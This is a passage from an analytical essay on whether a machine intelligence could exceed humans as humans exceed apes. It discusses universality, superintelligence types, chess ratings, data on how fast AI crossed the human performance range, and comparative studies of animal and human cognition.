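Vinding himself argues that there is a "zero-to-one" difference between chimpanzees and humans, because humans have symbolic language for complex concepts and build on their ancestors' inventions, and chimpanzees don't. He argues that a difference of this kind can't happen again. We already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent species could only improve the predictions slightly. Biologists can still refine the theory of evolution, but it has already been discovered. Humans once got energy only by digesting food. They now use hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and using even more would only be a difference in quantity.

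Nobody can repeat a first step, but other first steps may remain. If a machine had an ability that no human has, that change from zero to one would also be unique. Physicists in the 1890s could predict the motion of the planets very accurately, and might have concluded that only refinements were left. Quantum mechanics then explained why atoms are stable and made the transistor possible, though it hardly improved predictions about planets. Vinding expects future advances to matter less than the change from no science to all the science we have. That may well be right, because that change was so large, but it is a judgement about what remains to be discovered.

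Vinding also places most of the leap late in human history. Early humans, like chimpanzees, knew none of the physics that physicists know today. But they presumably had roughly the same potential to learn mathematics as we do, and lacked only a culture that could teach it to them. If so, much of the visible gap between us and chimpanzees came from the growth of culture rather than from changes in individual brains. This weakens the analogy that AI will be to us as we are to chimpanzees, because the gap doesn't show what a better brain could achieve by itself. But it also means that Vinding's examples of what humans know don't show the limits of a single human mind.

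### What universality guarantees

A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, because they can follow its program one step at a time. Computer scientists call this ability universality. No chimpanzee has learned to do this, so the threshold is real in at least this respect.

The guarantee places no limit on the time or paper required. Suppose that a machine performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a person imitates it on paper at one operation a second without stopping. Reproducing one second of the machine's work would take 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years. At 40 steps to a sheet, the paper would form a stack about 2.5 million kilometres high, more than six times the distance to the Moon. If all eight billion people shared the work perfectly, they would reproduce one second of the machine's work in about 35 hours, and one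 hour of it in about 14 years.

A contributor to the discussion of Deutsch's book objects, much as LeCun did to Hassabis, that no finite mind is truly universal, and adds that a shortage of memory also limits which theories a mind can entertain. Deutsch answers this objection in his interview with Patel by separating limits of time and memory from limits of computational capacity. A simple pocket calculator can't run a chess program even if we make it a million times faster, whereas a slow computer can run one given enough time and memory. This distinction is sound, but it may not matter to someone who has to act soon.

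Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. Another contributor says that, with endless time and paper, they could work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows very fast, without understanding the result. The philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" comes up in the same discussion. In it, someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written instructions. A young child could likewise learn to move logical symbols around correctly without knowing why anyone would want to.

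Defenders of universality can use this distinction too. If understanding isn't the same as carrying out every step, 32 million years is the wrong estimate of how long understanding would take. An explanation is often much shorter than the search that found it. A computer might need years to find the two prime factors of a large number, but a patient person could check the answer by multiplying them on paper. Other results have no known short explanation. In 1976, mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. People can understand the strategy of that proof, but nobody works through all the cases in their head.

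Understanding some things might take more memory or time than a human brain has. Deutsch's main answer is that we can improve ourselves. People have always used pencil and paper to understand things they couldn't hold in their heads, and they can use computers in the same way. This works only if the improvements arrive in time. It also changes the comparison, because Chalmers counts people with brain implants as artificial and leaves them out of his human baseline. Even if an upgraded person could understand everything a machine can, the machine might still be far beyond anyone alive today.

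We can therefore predict very little about what happens in practice from what a mind could understand in principle. In a war or a market, the slower of two minds would lose even if both could understand the same things. What a mind could understand in principle matters more for questions without a deadline, such as whether there are laws of physics that humans will never be able to understand.

### Could there be a better program?

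Deutsch guesses that the program of a human mind could be transferred into an ape's brain, though this would require intricate changes to its neurons. So in his view apes mostly lack the right program. But if the same brain could run either a human mind or an ape's, being able to run any program doesn't make a mind a good thinker. The hardware argument therefore can't rule out a program as far above ours as ours is above the ape's. To rule that out, Deutsch must also claim that the ability to explain has no higher level.

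Deutsch defends that claim by putting the burden of proof on his opponents. Anyone can assert that a problem is beyond human understanding, just as anyone can assert that a robot has replaced the person they are talking to. He argues that we should not accept such an assertion without an explanation of why the problem is beyond us. He acknowledges that his own view, that all interesting problems are solvable, is a philosophical theory that no experiment could disprove. His argument is a good reason to keep trying to solve hard problems, but it gives much weaker support to the prediction that no mind will ever outclass ours. Nobody has proved a theorem about explanation comparable to those about universal computers.

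Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between people. He said that 21% to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that the group is too large for brain defects to be the cause. He thinks these people would first have to learn much of an unfamiliar intellectual culture, as his own relatives learned new languages when they had to emigrate.

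Patel then mentioned identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some trait might lead parents to treat both twins similarly at a certain age. This is possible, but nobody has identified such a trait. Still, the correlation doesn't refute universality, because IQ tests measure what people can do in an hour or so, while Deutsch's claim concerns what they could learn with unlimited time and the right circumstances.

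They also disagreed about animals. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at the handle to open a door, apparently testing an idea. If a cat can have a limited kind of creativity, humans might have a larger but still limited kind. Deutsch attributed the jump to sophisticated inherited programs, like those that let a wolf run through a forest it has never seen. He said an animal can't tell a story, even when it can do something more complicated than the story describes. If careful experiments showed that apes form simple explanations, the step from ape to human would look more like a matter of degree.

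### Speed and quality

Nick Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence directly contradicts the fourth view. A quality superintelligence is about as fast as a human but much better at thinking. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, it could do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, even if it were no better or faster at the things we can do. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. He also describes speed superintelligence, which does what humans do, only faster, and collective superintelligence, which combines many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts.

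If time didn't matter, a mind's quality would reduce to its speed, because a patient person with enough paper could imitate any mind that runs on a computer. But speed doesn't give every mind new abilities. Vinge noted that even a very fast-thinking dog couldn't play chess. A contributor to the 1998 collection repeats this point and adds that a human who thought very fast would still have a limited imagination and would struggle with long chains of reasoning.

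Defenders of the threshold can answer that humans have crossed it and the dog has not. A fast human can write things down, study logic and correct mistakes. These abilities make up for many of our weaknesses, but perhaps not all of them. Paper can store fifty facts, but noticing how they fit together may require having many of them in mind at once. A person who can think of only a few at a time could try the combinations one by one, but if the connection involved any five of the fifty facts, there would be over two million to try.

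Bostrom allows that the types of superintelligence may differ less than they seem to. A speed superintelligence, for instance, could use its extra time to design a quality superintelligence. If he is right, fast human-like minds could eventually do indirectly whatever better minds can do. This partly supports Deutsch, though the fast minds would succeed by building something that thinks better than they do.

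Bostrom also doubts that humans are anywhere near the best possible thinkers. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he describes us as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He says we filled that role because we got there first, rather than because we were especially well suited to it. The reasoning is that if ability rises gradually over millions of years, the first species to reach the necessary level will start building cities long before evolution makes it any cleverer.

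This remark also assumes a threshold, so it contradicts Deutsch less than it seems to. The first programmable electronic computers were close to the weakest machines that could run general programs. With enough time and memory, they could in principle compute anything that later computers can, but modern computers are fast enough to finish a forecast of tomorrow's weather in time for it to be useful. Humans could likewise be universal explainers and still be about the least capable ones possible.

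### The village idiot and Einstein

The two sides also disagree about how much of the scale of intelligence humans occupy. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argues that because we deal only with other people in everyday life, we picture a misleading scale that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He draws a longer scale with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end, and the last two almost at the same point. On this scale, a machine that matched the least able people would need only a small further improvement to surpass the most able.

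The main reason to believe this is that human brains are nearly identical to one another when compared with the brains of other species. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replies that similar designs can perform very differently. Grace's example is a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing one might take an afternoon, because most of the design work is already in the car. But someone who has just built a first car that reaches walking pace may be two centuries from a rocket car. Likewise, a machine that performs as badly as an impaired person doesn't contain most of the design of a genius. Grace also points out that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI didn't quickly surpass living people once it could do as much as a dead person.

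Differences in ability among people are weak evidence of how hard it is to improve on them. AI Impacts explains that harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually. Some people would therefore be more able than others even if it were very hard to design a better brain. This rebuts an argument for Yudkowsky's scale but does not show that the scale is wrong.

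Evidence for a wide human range usually comes from large differences in performance. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. These people were probably all well above average at their subject. But the size of the differences also depends on the measure, since a hard enough exam gives many people zero and an easy one gives nearly everyone full marks. A researcher's output may depend on funding and assistants as well as ability.

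### The chess argument

Vinding uses chess players' Elo ratings to test the idea that humans occupy a narrow band. He puts an early beginner at about 300, a novice at 800 and an expert at 2000 to 2199. The highest rating any human has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated around 3600. On these figures, the distance from beginner to Carlsen is more than three times the distance from Carlsen to perfection.

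A rating gap translates into an expected score as follows, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half a point:

weaker player's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

For a gap of 700 points, the weaker player's expected score is about 1.7%. In 100 games, the weaker player might get three or four draws and no wins. The exact gap between Carlsen and 3600 is 718 points, which gives 1.6%. By the same formula, a beginner who played Carlsen would score one point in nearly three million games, though nobody has tested the formula over such a gap.

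Vinding's ceiling of 3600 is doubtful. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found no particular upper limit. It reports that the best program on a Swedish rating list had reached 3558 by July 2020, up 29 points from the previous year. At that pace, the best program would have passed 3600 around the end of 2021. Ratings of programs and humans are also hard to compare, because each group mostly plays its own members. Carlsen's distance from perfect play could therefore be larger than 718 points.

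A low ceiling may also reflect the game more than the players. No mind could play noughts and crosses better than an adult who plays it perfectly, and chess is probably a draw with perfect play, which limits how much a better player can gain against a good opponent. Designing a new drug or running a company has no such obvious limit. Vinding acknowledges that chess doesn't represent all abilities. Chess does show that humans can cover most of the useful range in at least one difficult activity. It also shows that a small remaining gap can matter a lot, since a player with an expected score of 1.6% loses almost every game.

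### How long AI took to cross the human range

Researchers can also estimate how wide the range of human ability is by how long AI took to get from a beginner's level to that of the best humans. For chess, AI Impacts dates the start to 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800. The end date depends on the measure. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but the top machine rating passed the highest human rating only in 2006, 49 years after the start.

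AI took about 38 years to cross the range of human performance in draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. It took more than 30 years in the board game Go (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*) and about 21 in the strategy video game StarCraft (Korzekwa 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*), but only three in image classification (AI Impacts 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*).

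If Yudkowsky's scale applied to these tasks, AI should have taken much longer to reach beginner level than to go from there to the top.

| Task | From first attempt to beginner level | From beginner to top human level | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | About 4 to 10 years | About 38 years (1956–1994) | The program drew with the best player, who then withdrew because of illness |
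| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years (1957–2006) | Early ratings are unreliable |
| Go | Less than 19 years | More than 30 years (before 1987–2017) | Nobody knows exactly when programs reached beginner level |
| StarCraft | About 0 years | About 21 years (1998–2018) | The program beat a strong professional, not the world's best player |
| Image classification | Over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | Nobody knows how well the best humans could do |

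Only image classification fits that pattern. The four games are evidence for a wide range, and so is the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors identify from photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found that automated systems started just below expert level and still took around ten years to reach it.

The image result is based on very few people. The beginner level comes from five people, the researchers and their friends, who named the right category within five guesses for between 74% and 89% of the pictures, with a median of 81%. For the trained level, AI Impacts used a single person who had studied the categories and had an error rate of 5.1%. The best program's error rate was 15.3% in 2012 and about 4.5% in 2015. Unlike beginners at chess, the image "beginners" had practised all their lives, by recognising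 things such as dogs and chairs. On tasks that everyone practises from birth, the gap between ordinary and excellent performance may be small because few people perform badly.

The games have a different bias. Programmers gave the early chess programs the rules and a way to judge positions, so the programs could start at the level of a human beginner, whereas a chimpanzee can't play chess. Most of the distance on Yudkowsky's scale lies beyond Einstein, and the games provide little evidence about the part below the village idiot either, because the programmers' help let the programs skip it. AI Impacts also warns that most of its early examples were board games and that general intelligence may behave differently.

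More recent progress has sometimes been much faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI published in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI score was about 5% when the set was released and 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43 between them.

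The problems don't span the human range, so this is weaker evidence for a narrow range than it looks. Almost everyone would score zero, including most people with a degree in mathematics, so a system that scored 5% was already far ahead of the typical person. A specialist might solve the problems in one field and fail in the others, so 97.6% may be beyond any single mathematician. The fourteen months therefore cover the top of the human range and perhaps some distance above it. Many other tests also leave out the lower part of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* was meant to time AI's progress from the worst human performance to the best, but the project changed partly because researchers had compared some programs only with experts.

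The number of years also depends on how fast AI was improving, as well as how far it had to go. In the 1950s, only a few people worked on draughts programs, and their computers were extremely slow by modern standards. A fourteen-month crossing in 2026 could cover as much ground as a forty-year crossing that began in 1956. To compare the widths, we would need to test beginners, ordinary practitioners and the best humans on the same problems, and measure how much computing power and research AI needed to get from each level to the next.

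## How human brains and abilities differ from those of other species

We can learn little from game-playing programs about the lower part of Yudkowsky's scale, where he puts the mouse and the chimpanzee, so evidence about that part has to come from other animals. If humans simply have more of the abilities that chimpanzees have, some other mind could have more of them than we do, which fits the view that superintelligence is relative. But if humans have a new kind of ability, as Vinding and Deutsch believe, it may be that no later mind can repeat the step from ape to human.

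### Degree or kind

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin called the difference between the minds of humans and the higher animals "one of degree and not of kind". Most researchers who compare species have since agreed with him.

In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed the null hypothesis that all vertebrates except humans are equally intelligent. A null hypothesis is an assumption of no difference, which researchers keep until the evidence rules it out. If a goldfish fails a test that a monkey passes, the goldfish may be less intelligent, or it may see the objects poorly, care less about the food or have no good way to respond. Macphail argued that nobody had ruled out such explanations for the reported differences between species. He made an exception for humans because they have language.

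His hypothesis is hard to refute, because there is always another condition to vary. But Cantlon and Piantadosi point out in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that species also differ in how they solve a task. In one type of experiment, an animal learns that object A brings food and object B doesn't, and then the experimenters repeatedly reverse which object brings food. Apes work out a general rule, such as switching objects as soon as the food stops coming. Lemurs learn the first choice quickly but have to learn each reversal almost from scratch. Poor eyesight or a lack of appetite is unlikely to explain the lemurs' difficulty, because either would probably have slowed the first choice too.

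In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that a deep break separates humans from all other animals. They accept that many species notice relations they can perceive, such as two objects looking the same. In their view, only humans reason about relations between relations. A young child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although birds don't look like dogs and nests don't look like doghouses. Penn and his colleagues trace language, causal reasoning and the understanding of other minds partly to this ability.

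Some animals also seem able to compare relations. In a common test, an animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose BB rather than CD. If it sees two different objects, EF, it has to choose GH rather than JJ. Apes, baboons and pigeons have all passed versions of this test. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without comparing relations, by choosing the pair that looks about as varied as the one it was shown.

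Entropy is a common measure of variety. A display of n different icons has an entropy of log₂(n) bits, and a display of identical icons has an entropy of zero. Sixteen different icons therefore have 4 bits, but two have only 1 bit, which is much harder to tell from zero. In an experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues, two baboons and two humans learned the task with sixteen icons. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the humans did almost as well as before. The baboons still recognised "same" but fell to chance on "different", as we would expect if they were judging variety, though this result comes from only two baboons.

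### What the critics dispute

In one of the many replies the journal printed, the biologists Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton describe scrub-jays, which hide food and sometimes steal from one another. Jays that had stolen food later moved their own if another bird had watched them hide it, but jays that had watched others hide food and never had a chance to steal it did not move theirs. Emery and Clayton think the thieves expected other birds to steal as they had, which would require reasoning about something they could not see.

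Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals may lack the right experience rather than the ability. Nobody yet knows which childhood experiences prepare humans for relational thought, and animals that had them might do better. The psychologists Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie give some support to this idea, reporting that of five chimpanzees that attempted the matching test, only the four with earlier training in symbols succeeded. Lack of language also holds humans back. Deaf children in Turkey who had grown up without a conventional language did much worse than hearing children at matching positions in two sets of shelves, although both groups had done equally well on a simpler spatial task.

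Other critics accept the break but argue that it hasn't been explained. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that saying humans can reason about higher-order relations only redescribes the difference. Explaining it would require showing why other animals can't do the same. The linguist Derek Bickerton proposes that words caused the difference. He suggests that an animal may store what a leopard looks like, sounds like and smells like in separate parts of its brain, without having one unified idea of a leopard that it can think about when none is present. He offers this as a supposition and challenges others to find evidence against it.

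Part of the dispute is about what "kind" means. The psychologist Gordon Burghardt takes up four possibilities from the philosopher Mortimer Adler:

- One species has more of a trait than another, with every intermediate amount possible. This is a difference of degree.
- One species has so little of a trait that it seems to have none, and the intermediate cases are missing. The difference in kind is only apparent.
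- Gradual change in one quantity produces a new property at a threshold, as when ice melts. The difference in kind is real, but it has an ordinary cause.
- One species has something that no gradual change could produce, such as an immaterial soul. Adler called this a radical difference in kind and believed that humans have one.

Burghardt thinks that Penn and his colleagues have a threshold in mind, while most defenders of Darwin think the difference in kind is only apparent. This makes the two sides much closer than the title *Darwin's mistake* suggests. Penn and his colleagues themselves describe the break as a difference in the "degree" to which humans and other animals approximate a system that manipulates symbols by rules, as a computer does.

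Missing intermediates make the gap between humans and other species more striking. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) argues that the human mind seems to stand apart because all our closest relatives have died out. An autapomorphy is a trait that a species has and its close relatives lack. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, humans are the only primates that imitate sounds, though seals do too. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, we might see a series of small steps where we now see one large one, but the distance from chimpanzees to humans would be just as great.

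Being unique is also different from being superior. *One Biology and the Status of Humans* argues that every species is unique and that humans are no more so than others. Laland and Seed (2021) write in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* that human cognitive uniqueness is still poorly understood. The encyclopedia credits them with the idea that humans may be distinctive in their combination of traits, even if each trait exists in some other species.

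### Large brains evolved more than once

Brains did not evolve steadily towards the human brain. After an asteroid impact helped wipe out the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago, mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues found in 2022 that, as a result, mammals' brains became smaller relative to their bodies for about ten million years. Relative brain size rose only later, and separately in several groups.

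Toothed whales, which include dolphins, evolved larger brains relative to their bodies when they first appeared about 35 million years ago, and again about 15 million years ago. Apes, crows and parrots also evolved large brains for their size. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago and had a small brain, so birds must have evolved their abilities separately. Octopuses are even more distantly related to us, and our last common ancestor with them was probably something like a worm. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. These separate cases suggest that natural selection can favour complex behaviour in very different animals, although only humans have gone on to build instruments such as telescopes.

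Comparing brains across such animals requires a measure. Absolute size is a poor one, because large bodies tend to have large brains. The psychologist Harry Jerison therefore compared each brain with the one we would expect in a typical mammal of the same weight. With both masses in grams, his encephalization quotient is:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

A person who weighs 65 kilograms has an expected brain mass of about 194 grams, so an actual brain of 1,350 grams gives an EQ of about 7. By the same formula, a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain and a 45-kilogram body has an EQ of about 2.6, and an elephant with a 4-kilogram brain and a 4-tonne body has an EQ of about 1.3.

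The quotient ranks humans first, but it doesn't always match intelligence. If the person gains 20 kilograms, their EQ falls from 7 to 5.8, though they are no less intelligent. A capuchin monkey with a 70-gram brain and a 3-kilogram body scores about 2.8, well above a gorilla, although great apes usually do better than monkeys in learning experiments.

Researchers now often count neurons instead. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method that dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei. Researchers can then count the nuclei in a few small samples to estimate the number of neurons in the whole brain. The table gives approximate neuron counts for the whole brain and for the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that mammals use for much of their perception and planning.

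| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | Unknown | 37 billion |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion, in the corresponding part of the bird brain |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but about 98% of them lie outside the cortex, mostly in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Humans have more cortical neurons than elephants, but the pilot whale has more than twice as many as humans. Researchers counted the whale's neurons in thin slices of tissue instead of dissolving it, so the comparison is imperfect, but only a large error would put humans ahead.

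Ravens and other crows have far fewer neurons than apes but match them on many tests. The birds' neurons are small and tightly packed. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has roughly 157 million neurons per gram, compared with 64 million in a human brain.

Humans rank first by EQ, elephants by total neurons, pilot whales by cortical neurons and ravens by neuron density. The ranking depends on which measure we choose, which is the same weighting problem that arises with test scores. In the book excerpt on Science Friday, the primatologist Frans de Waal reports that researchers describe the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain with no disproportionately large areas. He similarly concludes that anatomy alone doesn't establish that humans are unique.

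### The pace of brain growth in human ancestors

About three million years ago, our ancestors had brains of roughly 450 cubic centimetres. The modern average is about 1,350, three times as large. The number of doublings is:

log₂(1,350 ÷ 450) = log₂(3) ≈ 1.6

Over three million years, this is one doubling every 1.9 million years. At 25 years per generation, that is about 120,000 generations, and the average brain grew by less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre in each, too little for any parent to notice.

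The starting and final brain sizes alone don't show how brains grew in between. At a constant doubling time, brains would have grown by about 330 cubic centimetres in the first half of the period and 570 in the second. At a constant 300 cubic centimetres per million years, they would have grown by 450 in each half. They might also have stayed the same size for long periods and grown suddenly whenever a new species appeared.

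Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested these possibilities with fossils from about seven million years of hominin evolution. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The study found that brain size relative to body size increased within individual species. This accounts for the overall rise, rather than larger-brained species replacing smaller-brained ones while each species' brain size stayed constant. The remaining differences between species were associated with body mass, not time. The increase within species was faster in more recent lineages.

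This counts against the idea that a sudden enlargement of the brain created the human mind. A new ability could still have appeared suddenly while the brain grew gradually, as ice melts at one temperature even if it warms slowly. The acceleration was also in brain volume, and we can't infer from it that intelligence accelerated in the same way.

Brain size is an unreliable guide to intelligence even among our relatives. Neanderthals had slightly larger brains than we do. *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from Indonesia, had a brain of about 380 cubic centimetres, smaller than that of many chimpanzees. Yet it apparently used fire and made tools as sophisticated as those of *Homo erectus*, according to *Evolution of human intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki, though researchers dispute the evidence for fire.

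They also dispute how our brains have changed since. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely more on knowledge held by others, and compared this with the division of labour among ants. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski replied in 2022 that more than half of the skulls in the sample came from the last century, so the data could not show when a change began. In their own analysis, they found no shrinkage in recent millennia. DeSilva and colleagues answered that brains have become smaller since the last ice age and that only the timing is uncertain.

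Human brains did not grow during the few thousand years in which people invented writing and mathematics. Some of the abilities these inventions required may be much older. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* compares marks that hunter-gatherers carved on objects in Central Europe with the earliest forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, and finds that both could encode about the same amount of information. Nobody knows what the carved marks meant, so this is evidence of how much they could have recorded, but it doesn't show that they were writing.

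### Apes and children

Experiments with living apes offer a more direct comparison. In the best-known one, mentioned earlier, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*) tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. They chose this age because the children had not yet learned to read or been to school.

The children, chimpanzees and orangutans all attempted sixteen tasks. Ten were physical tasks, such as following a hidden reward when the containers moved, choosing the larger of two amounts or using a stick to reach something. The other six were social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone, following a person's gaze or working out what someone was trying to do. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans did somewhat worse. On the social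 tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes got 33% to 36%.

Herrmann and colleagues argue that humans have evolved special social skills, which appear early and let children learn what their group knows. On this account, much of the later gap in physical reasoning between humans and other species comes from culture.

The psychologist R. Allen Gardner objects that the experimenters stood in full view and could have given hints without knowing it. He mentions Basso, a chimpanzee in the Frankfurt zoo who seemed to do arithmetic. When an investigator asked her trainer to think of wrong answers, Basso chose those, because she was choosing whichever card the trainer looked at. If hints were the whole explanation, we might expect children to have done better on the physical tasks as well, but they didn't. But hints may have mattered more on the social tasks, and picking up human hints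 is itself a social skill.

Gardner also objected that the children had grown up in homes with people and the apes had not, and this objection is harder to answer. Emery and Clayton add that such tests use humans as the social partners, so only the apes have to deal with another species. In a fair test, toddlers would have to follow a chimpanzee's gaze.

The origin of the social gap is also uncertain. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses Kliesch's hypothesis that the gap starts in the first year of life. A young chimpanzee can soon move about and explore alone. A human baby is just as curious but can't yet do this, so it watches its caregivers and learns from them. If this is right, a large difference in how the two species learn could begin with slow muscle development rather than a special faculty for understanding minds.

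### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

In at least one experiment, a chimpanzee seemed to beat humans at remembering numerals after a very brief look. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported the result in 2007. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen, white squares then covered them, and Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, had to touch the squares in numerical order. He got about 80% of the trials right even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds. University students did about as well as he did when the numerals were visible for longer, but they got only about 40% right at 210 milliseconds.

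The comparison was unequal because Ayumu had practised and the students had not. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a year of training with four sessions a week and 50 trials per session, or about 10,000 trials in total. In later studies, people who practised matched Ayumu's accuracy with five numerals.

Accounts conflict on how chimpanzees and humans compare when there are more numerals. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that with six items chimpanzees scored 65% and humans 80%. De Waal writes that Ayumu remembers up to nine numerals with 80% accuracy, which no human had managed. The two chimpanzee figures may come from different versions of the task. In one that De Waal describes, the numerals disappear only when the chimpanzee touches the first of them, so he can study them for as long as he likes. Neither account is neutral, since De Waal presents the result as a blow to human pride and Cantlon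 and Piantadosi have a theory that predicts human superiority.

If chimpanzees clearly outperformed equally trained humans on this task, it would be the single exception that keeps humans from meeting Good's standard. Experiments so far haven't shown this. On the version of the task that researchers have compared most carefully, humans with as much practice as the chimpanzee Ayumu did as well as he did.

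### The case for greater capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi try to explain the whole range of human abilities by one difference of degree. They propose that humans have a greater information capacity, which is the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They reject explanations based on what they call silver bullets, which are single special abilities such as grammar or an understanding of other minds. A silver bullet for language, for example, would not explain mathematics.

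The theory predicts that humans will do better even on simple tasks that involve no language or social understanding. They cite the following results, among others.

| Task | Humans | Other species |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the odd one out of three objects, trials needed for 90% accuracy | 203 at ages 3 to 5, 96 at age 6 | Chimpanzees 2,208, monkeys 3,508 |
| Telling sequences apart, trials needed for 90% accuracy | 30 | Macaques 400 |
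| Repeating a series of positions, longest series above chance | 6 items | Baboons 4 items |
| Average length of utterances at the end of a language study | 3.19 units of meaning (a two-year-old child) | 1.15 (a bonobo of the same age) |

Memory of something just seen fades about three times as fast in monkeys as in humans, and about three times as fast in pigeons as in monkeys.

The size of the gap between chimpanzees and children evidently depends on the procedure and on how the researchers define success. Chimpanzees needed more than ten times as many trials as children here, but less than twice as many as young children in the study of the odd-one-out task cited earlier. Macphail's objection also applies, because children may find it easier than chimpanzees to guess what an experimenter wants.

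In this theory, a difference of degree could produce a difference of kind. Someone who can remember only three items at a time will never notice the repetition in ABAB, because it takes four items to see. Likewise, the analogy "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" has four terms, so a mind that can hold only three can't compare the two pairs. When Cantlon and Piantadosi tested a computer model that looks for rules in sequences, it found rules shorter than the sequences themselves only once it could hold more than four or five items. With less capacity, it could only memorize each sequence.

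Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, describe another way gradual change could do this. In their model, the memory of something gains 1 unit of weight each time the animal encounters it, and loses 0.1 units a minute. It becomes permanent at a weight of 4. An animal that sees a plant every five minutes will remember it permanently after about half an hour, but one that sees it once an hour never will, because the memory fades completely within ten minutes of each sighting.

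If evolution slows the loss to 0.01 units a minute, the animal that sees the plant once an hour gains 1 unit and loses 0.6 before the next sighting, so its memory becomes permanent after about eight hours. Changing this one number lets the animal learn something it could never have learned before, but it also makes more coincidences permanent. Lotem and Halpern conclude that evolution should tune memory to each species' surroundings. A longer memory is not always better, which makes it hard to rank species by capacity alone.

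### Objections to the capacity theory

Herrmann's experiment is hard for the theory to explain, because the children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi can answer that human capacity exceeds that of apes only from about the age of three, and that an ape can do whatever a younger child can. But that doesn't explain why the children, at two and a half, did much better on the social tasks. They suggest that learning from others requires more capacity than learning alone, because the learner can't choose the pace. This may be right, and it should be possible to test it by making the physical tasks as fast as the social ones.

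The anatomical evidence is also mixed. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that a higher density of neurons gives humans their capacity, and they also link capacity to the number of cortical neurons. But ravens have more than twice our neuron density, averaged over the whole brain, and pilot whales have more cortical neurons than we do. Either whales have abilities that nobody has discovered, or capacity also depends on how neurons connect and how fast they signal.

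Bermúdez's objection to Penn and his colleagues also applies here. Whenever an animal fails a task, we can say that the task required more capacity than the animal had. This explains the failure only if we can measure capacity independently, and Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that this is challenging. The amount of information in a task depends on how the animal represents it. A chess position is 32 separate facts for a beginner but only a few familiar patterns for a master.

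They also draw on a result from computer science. A machine whose memory is very small relative to the length of its input (growing more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of that length) can recognise only the simplest class of patterns. For example, it can't check whether a string of a's is followed by the same number of b's if the string can be any length, because it would have to store the number of a's. With a little more memory, a machine can recognise harder classes of patterns.

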